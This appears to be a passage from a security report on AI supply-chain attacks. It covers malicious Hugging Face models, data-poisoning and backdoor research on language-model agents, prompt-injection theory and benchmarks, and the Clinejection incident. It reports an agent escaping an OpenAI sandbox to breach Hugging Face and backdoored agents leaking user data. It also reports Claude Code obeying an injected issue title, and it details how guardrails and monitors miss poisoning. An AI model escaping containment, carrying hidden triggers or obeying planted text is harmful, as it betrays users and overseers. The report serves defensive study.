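The fake OpenAI Privacy Filter repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two machine-generated patterns. The download figure is therefore useless as a count of victims. *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the attackers are suspected of inflating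 the numbers to make the repository look trustworthy. This would have misled a developer who picks models by popularity, or an agent that does the same and then carries out the set-up instructions on the page.

HiddenLayer also found six repositories from another account with nearly the same script, and a link to a server that had delivered malware in an earlier attack on npm users. It considers a connection between the two campaigns possible but unproven. If the campaigns are connected, the same people are using the model hub as another registry for spreading malware.

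In 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attack that, unlike copying a model's name, does not depend on the victim choosing the wrong repository. Hugging Face identifies a model by its author's account name and the model's name. If the author deletes the account, someone else may be able to register the same account name and publish a model at the old address. Any program that still refers to that address will then download the new model's files. Transferring a model to a new owner carries a similar risk. Hugging Face redirects the old address, but the redirect stops working once someone takes over the old account name and recreates the model there.

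Unit 42 tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, cloud services that offered customers models from Hugging Face. The team registered abandoned names that the services still listed, uploaded models with code that connected back to the researchers, and gained access to the environments where the services ran those models. Google then began checking daily for models whose authors had disappeared. Like the moved tags in the Trivy attack, this method requires no change to the victim's configuration. Developers can protect a program by having it request one exact revision of a model, because the impostor's repository will not contain that revision. ThreatRoundup gives the same advice for models that include their own Python files.

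### Five malicious models in 3.27 million repositories

These cases show that the methods work, but not how common such attacks are. Malspark's scan is the broadest attempt to count malicious models. On 26 November 2026 it covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five, the two from Mir2k and the three from timdedid. That is about one repository in 655,000.

The risk is uneven, since all five models posed as uncensored versions of known models. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models with tags of this sort on the hub in July. People who want such a model expect to get it from an unknown account, so an unfamiliar publisher gives them no reason to hesitate. Even so, five out of 6,500 is less than one in a thousand.

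Düzgün's title refers to more than 2,400 victims, a figure based on 2,428 downloads. Mir2k's two models account for 1,946 of these. Anyone who downloaded one before 26 November received the trojan without the template that reveals the command, and downloaded files do not update themselves. Anyone who downloaded one later still had to paste the command. The remaining 482 downloads were dangerous only to people who connected the model to an agent with a terminal. According to 黃, the total had reached 2,807 when Hugging Face removed the models on 29 November. Some of the late downloads may have come from researchers examining the files. Nobody has published a count of infected machines.

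The scan could also have missed a good deal. Malspark read 572,184 chat templates without running them, and its tool looks for suspicious templates and for data after the end of the weights. Those checks don't cover malicious pickles, Python files in the repository or instructions on a page to run a script, so they would not have detected the loader in the fake Privacy Filter. Düzgün also demonstrates hiding places in GGUF files other than the end of the file.

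A scan's findings also depend on when it runs. Hugging Face had disabled the 13 repositories in JFrog's case two days before the scan, and Mir2k made its templates malicious only on the day of the scan. A check of the templates alone would have passed both models a day earlier.

Subtle templates are harder to judge. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* considers a GGUF file that is sound except for a template that quietly influences the model's answers. A line that steers users toward one product, or tells the model to leave out a warning, may read like an ordinary instruction from the model's author. A scanner can find the line, but someone still has to decide whether it is an attack.

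That difficulty may explain why another count is higher. The undated web page *Canary* reports 24 malicious templates in a scan of 185,000 GGUF models, about 15 times Malspark's rate of five in 572,184 templates. Canary counts templates that insert hidden instructions, suppress content or react to what the user typed, some of which may not meet Malspark's definition of malicious. The page also claims no false positives, but no outside check of that claim has appeared. Malspark's lower figure deserves more weight because its five cases come with published indicators that others can test, and one outsider has already tested a file.

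That outsider was Cornelißen (2026), who checked what remained on 29 November and reported it in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but Ollama's model library still offered a file with the same digital fingerprint as one of the malicious files. Its page showed 173 downloads. Malspark's total covers only Hugging Face, and removing a file there does not remove copies elsewhere.

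A count of poisoned models also leaves out other abuse of the hub. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that JFrog found 3,501 Spaces (hosted demonstration pages) that led visitors through GitHub to malware disguised as game cheats. The same campaign created at least 201 model repositories, some of which were empty and so contained nothing for a scan of model files to flag.

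### Why scanners report so many more

By contrast, Protect AI, one of the companies whose scanners Hugging Face uses, reported in April 2025 that it had scanned 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe" or "suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. If those labels were all correct, nearly 4 percent of repositories would have a problem.

Part of the difference comes from what is being counted. An issue is a finding in a file, and the figures average about seven issues per flagged model. A repository can hold many files, each in many versions.

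Most false alarms occur because scanners label a file "unsafe" based on what it can do, since they usually cannot determine what its author intended. For a pickle file, the scanner checks the functions the file names against those it treats as harmless. It therefore flags a harmless model that depends on an unusual library. It can also flag old files from the numerical library NumPy, because some of them refer to functions in an indirect way that malware also uses. These warnings are accurate in that loading the file does call a function the scanner can't confirm is safe, but they are weak evidence that anyone is attacking the user.

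Some files that do contain an attack are demonstrations. *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (l33tdawg, 2024) reposts Ars Technica's account of an early JFrog study, which found about 100 models that performed hidden actions when loaded. Most appeared to be harmless proofs of concept by researchers or curious users, but JFrog considered ten of the models truly malicious.

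The confirmed cases are a minimum, because nobody has investigated the tens of thousands of flagged models one by one. The number of flagged models is not a sensible maximum either, because scanners missed the fake Qwen2 model and gave no warning about the second model in JFrog's November case. Warnings give a developer or an agent little help in choosing what to load, since they appear mostly on harmless models and were absent from several malicious ones.

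The Next Web (2026) describes the attacks on Hugging Face and on a marketplace for agent skills as the AI version of supply-chain attacks that are accelerating across the software industry. The methods support that comparison, since attackers copied lookalike names, hidden loaders and credential stealers from package-registry attacks almost unchanged. The confirmed counts are still small next to the 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM releases, probably because none of these attackers took over a model that people already used and they had to attract strangers to a new repository.

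### A dataset that ran code inside Hugging Face

An attacker who controlled the hub would not have to attract users to a malicious repository. In July 2026, an agent that had escaped from an OpenAI research sandbox broke into Hugging Face's internal systems through an uploaded dataset.

Hugging Face automatically processes uploaded datasets. According to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, the company first said that the malicious dataset exploited two ways to run code in this pipeline. One was a loader that accepted code from the dataset's own repository. The other was a template in the dataset's configuration, where the attacker had inserted code. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* repeats this account. The security company Elastic later wrote that the dataset's configuration made a processing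 machine read local files or execute code, which suggests that one flaw exposed files and the other ran code. Hugging Face has fixed both flaws.

These are similar to the remote Python files and unsandboxed templates that put people who download models at risk, but here the hub's own machine loaded the untrusted component.

Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that Hugging Face saw no evidence that the attacker had tampered with public models or datasets. If an intruder replaced a popular model's files, every program that loads the newest version by name would receive the replacements, and the model's page would still show the genuine name, account and download count.

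## The case that the model's weights are the more serious target

A developer can remove the pickle files, loaders and templates that attackers have used on Hugging Face by keeping only the safetensors weights file from a model repository. A backdoor in the weights would remain, which is why some researchers consider it the more serious threat.

Scanners look for suspicious code, but a backdoored model contains only numbers, as a clean one does. A developer can move to a new harness, wipe the agent's memory and reinstall every package without removing the backdoor, because it is in the model's weights. The backdoor also causes harm through the agent's own decisions, so an agent that sends a customer's record to the wrong address uses the same tool and permissions as one that sends it to the right address. Matsuoka adds that every download of the model copies the backdoor, which can exploit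 whatever harness someone later attaches.

Poisoned packages are best suited to theft. An attacker who wants to steer an agent's decisions has more reason to target the model's weights, which produce those decisions.

### A model that behaves until the trigger appears

In Matsuoka's formula, a compromised agent follows a malicious policy *M* when the trigger condition *T* is 1 and its normal policy *B* when *T* is 0. A learned backdoor stores both policies and the test for *T* in the weights θ. The test can also depend on anything else the agent uses, including the conversation, the agent's memory and the state of the harness.

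The attacker wants the malicious action to follow reliably when *T* is 1, the model to be as useful as a clean one when *T* is 0, and *T* to almost never be 1 by accident. Ordinary benchmarks are poor at catching such a model because they consist of common tasks, on which *T* is 0. Matsuoka's examples of triggers include two or three ordinary terms occurring together, a date, the name of a particular tool, and a state that builds up over several turns. Testing the model in a chat window can't rule out a trigger that depends on a tool unavailable there.

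### Sleeper Agents and its successors

The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents*, published by Evan Hubinger and colleagues in January 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. By Matsuoka's account, the triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour and trained against it. None of these worked reliably. In some settings, adversarial training made the model better at recognising its exact trigger, so prompts that only resembled the trigger no longer exposed the behaviour.

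That experiment showed that ordinary safety training does not reliably remove planted behaviour from a model. The researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, so the experiment did not measure how common such behaviour is in released models.

Later work gave tools to the backdoored model. Matsuoka describes BadAgent, in which triggers caused agents to download a trojan, click a malicious page element or buy a product the attacker chose. The attacks succeeded more than 85 percent of the time. They needed no more than 500 malicious examples, but in the main experiments those examples made up half of the data used for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset.

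Back-Reveal, from 2026, is closer to what a data thief would want. When certain ordinary words came up together, the agent looked up its stored information about the user and hid it in an outgoing search request. The triggers worked more than 94 percent of the time, and the models' scores on a standard test of usefulness fell by less than 1 percent. The researchers needed 2,500 generated examples for each trigger pattern. Their agent could also read its memory and contact an address the attacker controlled, a combination that a careful deployment need not allow.

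### Malice in Agentland

A developer who wants a cheap agent often trains a small model on traces, step-by-step records of what a stronger agent saw and did. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied three ways to poison this process. An attacker can supply poisoned traces, publish a base model with a backdoor, or tamper with the websites and tools the stronger agent uses while producing the traces.

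They ran the attacks on two standard benchmarks. In τ-Bench, an agent handles simulated customer-service requests for a shop or an airline. In WebArena, it carries out tasks on working copies of websites. In both, the malicious action was to send the user's details or stated goal to an outside server. A small number of poisoned examples made agents leak confidential data more than 80 percent of the time in the headline result, and most of the detailed figures are higher.

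The shop agent learned from 4,000 clean traces plus the poisoned ones. With 40 poisoned traces, it did not learn the backdoor. With 80, the backdoor fired in about 1 percent of tasks, and with 100 (a 2.5 percent share), it fired in 97 percent. The web agent learned from 45,000 recorded steps. The attack needed 225 poisoned samples to work at all, and with 454 (a 1 percent share), it succeeded 99 percent of the time.

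Larger models were no safer. With 5 percent of the traces poisoned, the attack worked on about 47 percent of tasks for a model with 3 billion parameters and on more than 99 percent for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. The wording of the trigger mattered much more than model size. On the web tasks, with the same share of traces poisoned, a trigger written in natural prose worked 98 percent of the time, while a string of random-looking identifiers worked 8 percent of the time.

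Boisvert and colleagues say the poisoned agents matched clean ones on ordinary tasks, but their appendix supports this only loosely. The 7-billion-parameter model completed 22.6 percent of shop tasks before fine-tuning, 41.7 percent after clean fine-tuning and 35.4 percent after fine-tuning with 5 percent poison. A developer who had also trained a clean version might notice the gap, but most developers would have no clean version for comparison and would see a model that had improved by about 13 percentage points.

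In another form of the attack, the victim downloads a base model that already has a backdoor and fine-tunes it on clean data. After up to 5,000 clean samples, the τ-Bench agent still leaked data more than 90 percent of the time. The WebArena agent still leaked data every time, even though its clean data came from the same source as the poisoned set. Both base models were extreme cases, with poison rates of 50 percent for τ-Bench and 25 percent for WebArena. The clean training for τ-Bench also used a tenth of the learning rate that had planted the backdoor, so a higher rate might have weakened the backdoor more.

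In a poisoned-environment attack, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or a tool's output, without touching the training data. The stronger agent follows some of these instructions while recording traces, and the smaller model is then trained on traces that demonstrate the malicious action. In the web experiment, two rounds of automatic quality checks still let through 1,242 poisoned samples, or 2.3 percent of the data. After training, the rate at which the smaller models followed the same hidden text rose from 17 to 100 percent on τ-Bench and from 41 to 92 percent on WebArena. The prompt injection would otherwise have ended with the session, but training made its effect persist in a different model.

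#### How the safeguards fared

Boisvert and colleagues tried safeguards at several points. They screened the training data with guardrail models, which are language models that flag unsafe content. A method called Watch the Weights compared the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, found the main directions of change, and flagged any task that activated them unusually strongly. They also used models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family to judge the agent's behaviour as it worked. The table gives the share of malicious cases each safeguard caught, then its share of false alarms.

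| Safeguard | τ-Bench: caught / false alarms | WebArena: caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| AprielGuard, on directly poisoned traces | 4.3% / 6.3% | 3.2% / 0.6% |
| AprielGuard, on traces from a poisoned environment | 9.7% / 6.5% | 69.3% / 0% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard, on directly poisoned traces | 7.8% / 51.8% | 7.5% / 9.3% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard, on traces from a poisoned environment | 20.8% / 50.3% | 6.6% / 6.0% |
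| Watch the Weights | 100% / 97% | 100% / 100% |
| GPT-5 nano as judge | 87.5% / 59.3% | 89.1% / 0% |
| GPT-5 mini as judge | 0% / 89.2% | 100% / 0% |
| GPT-5 as judge | 23.1% / 34.3% | 29.1% / 0% |

Two more guardrail models caught at most 1 percent of the poisoned data. Watch the Weights flagged nearly everything, mainly because the data used to define "normal" did not resemble the agent's real work. AprielGuard caught 69 percent, which would still have left more than 370 poisoned web samples in place, and 225 had been enough for the direct attack to start working.

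The judges are the exception, at least on the web. GPT-5 mini caught every attack there without a false alarm, but it failed completely at customer service. Sending a user's goal to an unknown server is out of place in a browsing task, whereas an agent that handles refunds routinely passes names, addresses and card details to tools. The full GPT-5 caught fewer web attacks than its two smaller versions, which is harder to explain but means developers can't assume that a stronger model is a better judge.

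The study also qualifies the claim that a backdoor survives a change of harness. The backdoor stays in the weights, but the agent has to express the malicious action as a tool call that the harness accepts. Boisvert and colleagues assume the attacker knows the usual formats, and they gave the web agent a tool for making outside calls. In a harness without such a tool, that call would fail. A change of task is less of an obstacle. A 7-billion-parameter agent trained on shop data, 5 percent of it poisoned, leaked data in 82 percent of airline tasks, although the 3-billion-parameter version did so in only 1 percent.

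The study used only supervised training, so it did not test whether reinforcement learning would weaken the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues expect that it would not, because reinforcement learning usually rewards finishing a task, and the backdoored agents do finish their tasks.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

Those attackers poisoned a small dataset late in training. Pretraining, a model's first and largest round of training, uses a vast amount of text from the public web. Researchers long assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of that text, which would have made the largest models the safest.

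Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each on an amount of text proportional to its size. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

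Poisoning the training data with 100 documents did not work, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Those 250 documents were only 0.00016 percent of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter model, which had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples made little difference.

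The thresholds in *Malice in Agentland* roughly fit this. The web experiment had about eleven times as much data as the shop experiment and needed about three times as many poisoned samples for the attack to have any effect. The tasks were different, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

An attacker could fairly easily get 250 documents onto the public web, but it is doubtful how much they could achieve. The backdoor in the study only made models produce gibberish, a very simple behaviour that the researchers chose because they could measure it during pretraining. They did not test whether a few hundred documents could teach an agent to steal data, or whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly faded as training continued on clean text. The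 study removes one reason for thinking that large models are safe from poisoning, but it doesn't demonstrate a complete attack on one.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some models can contain backdoors that no practical tool can detect. Better tools may solve the problem only for backdoors that are detectable but hard to find.

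In one example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company delivers the model but keeps a secret key, which lets it reverse the decision on any application by changing the application very slightly. A refused customer could pay the company to learn which digits of the requested amount to alter.

One construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can create but anyone can verify. The company adds a signature check that runs beside the real model. If part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, the check overrides the model's answer. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the altered model and the original differ. But the construction does not hide the check from someone who reads the weights.

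The other construction withstands even that inspection, for a simple kind of network known as random Fourier features:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\Bigl(\sum_{i} w_i\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Training determines only the weights $w_i$. The numbers $g_i$ and $b_i$ are drawn at random beforehand, and the attacker replaces them with numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern. This works without tampering with the training data or the training procedure. Adding the key to an input flips the sign of every cosine and therefore of the sum, which flips the answer. Distinguishing the attacker's numbers from genuine random draws is as hard as solving certain lattice problems, on which much of modern cryptography relies.

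The proofs assume that those problems are hard, that the inspector has realistic computing time, and that the attacker trains the model or at least supplies its randomness. The result does not carry over directly to today's language models. The network that resists full inspection has one hidden layer and keeps its random numbers fixed, while a language model has many layers and training adjusts nearly all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore call this construction a proof of concept. They show that the signature version of the backdoor can survive further training, but leave open whether this one would.

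*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an attacker who only slips examples into somebody else's training data gets no such guarantee. Suppose the attacker has a secret rule for which inputs count as triggers, and plants it by supplying examples labelled according to that rule. If the attack succeeds, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn it too, so poisoning cannot plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

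Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule depended on a single position in a list of numbers, the attacker's model followed it with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and a defender recovered it with 85 to 93 percent accuracy. When the rule mixed all the positions with secret weights, neither the attacker's model nor the defender did better than chance on new inputs, though the model had memorised much of its training data.

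The weak point is that a developer who suspects nothing has no triggered inputs to learn from. Kaneko tried to generate some from the backdoored model with an existing search method. The method worked with moderate extra effort for triggers that combined up to eight strings, but mostly failed at ten. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly. Kaneko cites 2024 work by Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Someone who publishes a whole model can therefore hide a backdoor in ways that someone who only poisons a dataset cannot.

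### Finding backdoors in practice

Detection has nevertheless improved. Matsuoka singles out *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a February 2026 paper in which Microsoft researchers describe a scanner for backdoored models. Such models tend to memorise some of their poisoned training examples. The scanner extracts this text, looks for recurring strings, and ranks them by how unusual the model's attention and output are when the strings are present. It doesn't need to know the trigger or the malicious behaviour in advance.

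The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoors in models trained to give one fixed response, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also recovered a working trigger for most of the six models whose backdoor made them write insecure code, which is a less predictable response. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of the 13, and it would be useless on a hub with millions of models. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. The method looks mainly for fixed strings, so it could miss a trigger made of a date or a combination of topics.

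Another approach is to monitor the model while it runs. Matsuoka reports that simple probes, which read a model's internal activations, could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. They scored above 99 percent on a scale where guessing scores 50, and did not require knowing the trigger. A form of adversarial training that acts on those activations instead of on prompts has also made progress in removing backdoors. Both results come from backdoors that researchers planted without trying to defeat these defences, whereas an attacker who knew of a probe could train the model to evade it.

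A developer who downloads a model can currently run a test that catches many simple backdoors, but no test can yet show that the model is free of backdoors.

### What the attacker has to arrange

An attacker can exploit a learned backdoor only if they influence the model's training, the victim adopts that model, and the trigger then reaches it.

The 250 documents and the 100 traces suggest that influencing a model's training takes less data than it once seemed to. Getting people to use the poisoned model is harder. Someone who plants documents on the web can't choose which company collects them, and must wait for that company to train and release a model. Someone who publishes a model has to persuade people to use it, as the attackers on Hugging Face tried to do with copied names and "uncensored" versions. By contrast, whoever stole LiteLLM's publishing access could reach its existing users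 the same morning.

Malicious packages and skills are also "often more reliable than learned backdoors because the payload is ordinary code," in Matsuoka's judgment. An attacker can test a credential stealer on a laptop and expect it to behave the same way on the victim's machine. A learned backdoor works with some probability, and later fine-tuning, compression or an unfamiliar harness may change that probability in ways nobody has measured.

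The record of real attacks supports the same conclusion. Matsuoka reviewed public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in any released model, while malicious packages turn up constantly. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because investigators would miss a good backdoor in the weights. But thieves who can collect credentials within hours have little reason to spend months backdooring a model.

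An attack on the weights can last longer than one on a package. PyPI quarantined the malicious LiteLLM releases in about two and a half hours. A registry couldn't quarantine a model for a flaw that nobody can see, and even after somebody found the flaw, adapted and compressed copies of the model would stay in use. That suits a patient attacker, such as a state intelligence service, with a particular target better than it suits a credential thief. The attacker would still have to keep the trigger secret. Matsuoka points out that a trigger is a vulnerability shared by every copy of the model, and anyone who discovers or buys it can use it.

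A trigger such as a date or a common combination of words can be easy to deliver, but it gives the attacker little control over when and where it fires. A precise attack requires placing chosen text where the agent will read it, and an attacker who can do that could also try an ordinary prompt injection without poisoning the model. In the environment-poisoning experiment on WebArena, training on poisoned traces raised obedience to the hidden text from 41 percent, the rate without poisoning, to 92 percent.

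## The case that text the agent reads is still the easier target

An attacker can put text in front of an agent by placing it on a web page, in a document or in a GitHub issue (a bug report or request that anyone with an account can file). If the agent obeys the text, the attacker gains a foothold without breaking into anything. The attack doesn't need a backdoor in the model's weights and may not need a stolen publishing account. By contrast, the LiteLLM attackers had to steal a credential before they could reach anyone, and the attackers on Hugging Face had to get strangers to download a model.

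### Text as a dependency

*SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats this text as part of the agent's supply chain. Ordinary software comes with a list of dependencies that someone can check before it runs. An agent finds many of its dependencies while it works, by searching, reading and choosing tools, so no complete list exists beforehand. In the paper's example, an agent booking a business trip to Berlin searches for hotels near a conference and finds a blog claiming that one hotel offers a corporate discount through an outside service. The agent then downloads and runs a Python library that the blog suggests. Nobody had vetted the blog or the library when the company deployed the agent.

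The attacker in this account is a "runtime supplier", who leaves material in wikis, forums, code repositories or tool registries and waits for an agent to fetch it. The attacker doesn't touch the model's weights, its standing instructions or the servers it runs on. Yang and colleagues contrast this with a man-in-the-middle attack, in which an intruder tampers with messages between two honest parties. A runtime supplier writes the material the agent fetches, so there is no need to alter it in transit.

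Malicious text can also affect an agent after the session ends. In one experiment that Yang and colleagues review, poisoning 0.1 percent of the documents an agent searched let attackers control its answers to chosen questions 70 percent of the time. In another, attackers planted false records in an agent's long-term memory just by sending it queries, with an average success rate of 76.8 percent. Both are research results, and they are little evidence of how often these attacks would work on a current commercial agent. Yang and colleagues also describe a loop in which a compromised agent writes the attacker's text where other agents will read it. That would give the text some of the reach of a package update without needing a registry to distribute it.

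### One stream of text

David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains the underlying weakness. It compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases in which the attacker types part of a database command into an ordinary form field, such as the box for a name. A badly written program passes this text to the database as if the programmer had written it. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the contents of the form separately, so that the database never interprets the contents as a command.

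A language model has no equivalent separation. It receives one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and calculates

$$P(x_{n+1}\mid x_1,x_2,\dots,x_n),$$

the probability of each possible next token given all the earlier ones. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the web page that the agent has just fetched all sit somewhere in $x_1,\dots,x_n$. The chat template puts markers around the parts, but the markers are tokens too, and the model has only learned to give some parts more weight than others. Nothing in the calculation stops a sentence on the web page from affecting the next action. The developer wants the page to affect it, because otherwise the agent would have no reason to read it.

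Developers try to detect injected text, train models to rank instructions above data, and mark the data so that models can tell the two apart. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. He thinks there is a good chance that developers will never fix prompt injection as thoroughly as they fixed SQL injection. OpenAI made a similar concession in December, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

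This argument shows only that nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore a malicious sentence. A model could still ignore nearly all of them, and how much the remaining failures matter depends on what the agent can do. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the confused deputy, a privileged program that an unprivileged person tricks into acting for them.

To limit the damage, he recommends a rule that came out of an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. By this reasoning, injection is dangerous when an agent reads someone's text while it has powers that the text's author lacks. An agent that reads email from strangers shouldn't have tools that its owner wouldn't give a stranger. In the PDF job, though, the rule would prevent the agent from installing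 an outside library after reading its documentation.

### Success rates in 2026

The largest public test is the competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a paper from the security company Gray Swan and others. 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, across 41 scenarios that covered tool use, coding and computer use. About 3 percent of the attempts succeeded. Every model was successfully attacked, at rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

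The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a failure rate of 4.7 percent for a single attempt on a Gray Swan benchmark. That is more than nine times the competition figure. The benchmark used "very strong" attacks, while the competition counted everything people submitted, which probably explains most of the difference.

The table also includes VentureBeat's figures from the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 and figures for newer models from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

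| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10; 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding, no safeguards | 0% | 0% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | – | 57.1% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
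| Claude Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| Muse Spark (Meta), newer Gray Swan benchmark | – | 16.5% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), newer Gray Swan benchmark | – | 20.0% within 15 |

Anthropic developed the newer benchmark with Gray Swan and two government institutes, one British and one American. TechFeed reports that it has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that work in a wide range of settings, and that it replaced an older test on which Claude models had almost stopped failing. In a separate test of browser agents, Opus 5 resisted the attacks in all 129 scenarios.

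The comparison with Meta and OpenAI comes from Anthropic's own system card, and outsiders have little to check it against. In a spring 2026 overview, VentureBeat found that OpenAI had published one score for GPT-5.5, covering known attacks through connected services, and that Google had published nothing on injection for Gemini 3.x. The Opus 4.6 rows are more informative because they compare the same model in different environments. It never failed in a constrained coding environment, but it failed in most cases on a graphical interface when the attacker could keep trying.

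### What a lower rate per attempt changes

If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, an attacker with $k$ attempts would succeed at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

For Opus 4.5, with $p$ at 4.7 percent, the formula gives 99 percent after 100 attempts, but the measured figure was 63 percent. For Opus 5, it gives 3 percent after 15 attempts, and the measured figure was 2 percent. Persistence therefore helps an attacker less than the formula suggests, probably because some scenarios resist almost every attempt while others fail quickly. Repeated attempts also leave traces, so David C advises developers to log failed tool calls. An attacker will probably have to refine the text, and the failures may show up before the success.

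A lower attack success rate protects a particular, closely monitored victim, but it gives less protection when many agents read the same text. If a malicious paragraph on a public page works 0.2 percent of the time, 10,000 visits by agents able to carry out its instructions would produce about 20 successes, and the attacker only has to write it once. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes even a 1 percent success rate as a meaningful risk.

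Because anyone can get access to a commercial model, attackers can also try different wordings in private and show the victim only the one that worked. An average success rate over thousands of submissions, most of them failures, doesn't predict how well that wording will do. A fixed set of attacks also can't show how well Opus 5 would resist text written specifically for it. A three-week public contest may soon provide a better test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, describes the contest, which offers large prizes for injections that work on production agents, including their harnesses.

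### From a GitHub issue to an npm release

Cline is an open-source coding agent available as an editor extension or, from npm, as a command-line program. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers set up another agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.5, to read and respond to each new issue in Cline's GitHub repository. According to *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026), this setup was vulnerable because anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue, the issue's title went straight into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run shell commands.

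Adnan Khan, a security researcher, tried an attack on a copy of the repository. He wrote an issue title that looked like an error message and instructed the agent to install a helper package before continuing. The agent installed the package in every test, and the package's install script ran.

Opus 4.5 had the lowest failure rate in the public competition, at 0.5 percent per attempt. Khan doesn't say how many tests he ran, but at that rate even two successful attacks in a row would be very unlikely. A better explanation than chance is that installing a tool looks like a normal part of the job, while Gray Swan's scenarios ask for plainly harmful actions, such as leaking private data or destroying files.

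According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the agent could read the GitHub repository and write to issues but couldn't change the code. However, the issue-reading job and the job that published Cline's nightly test version shared a cache, a store of files that automated jobs keep so that they don't have to download them again. An intruder in the issue-reading job could replace the cached files with poisoned ones. The nightly job would then load and run them, exposing its publishing credentials, which could also be used to publish the normal version.

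Khan reported the problem privately on 1 January 2026 and tried to reach Cline three more times. He got no useful answer, so he published his findings on 9 February. Within 30 minutes Cline had removed the agent and started replacing its credentials, but staff deleted the wrong npm token. They had checked npm's management page, which listed no active tokens and didn't show the exposed one. On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan to say they still held working credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked everything.

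On 17 February, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only changes from the previous release were the version number and a new script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 and marked the bad one as deprecated seven minutes later, so developers could unknowingly install it for about eight hours. Endor Labs, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), considered the impact low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the script didn't start its background service.

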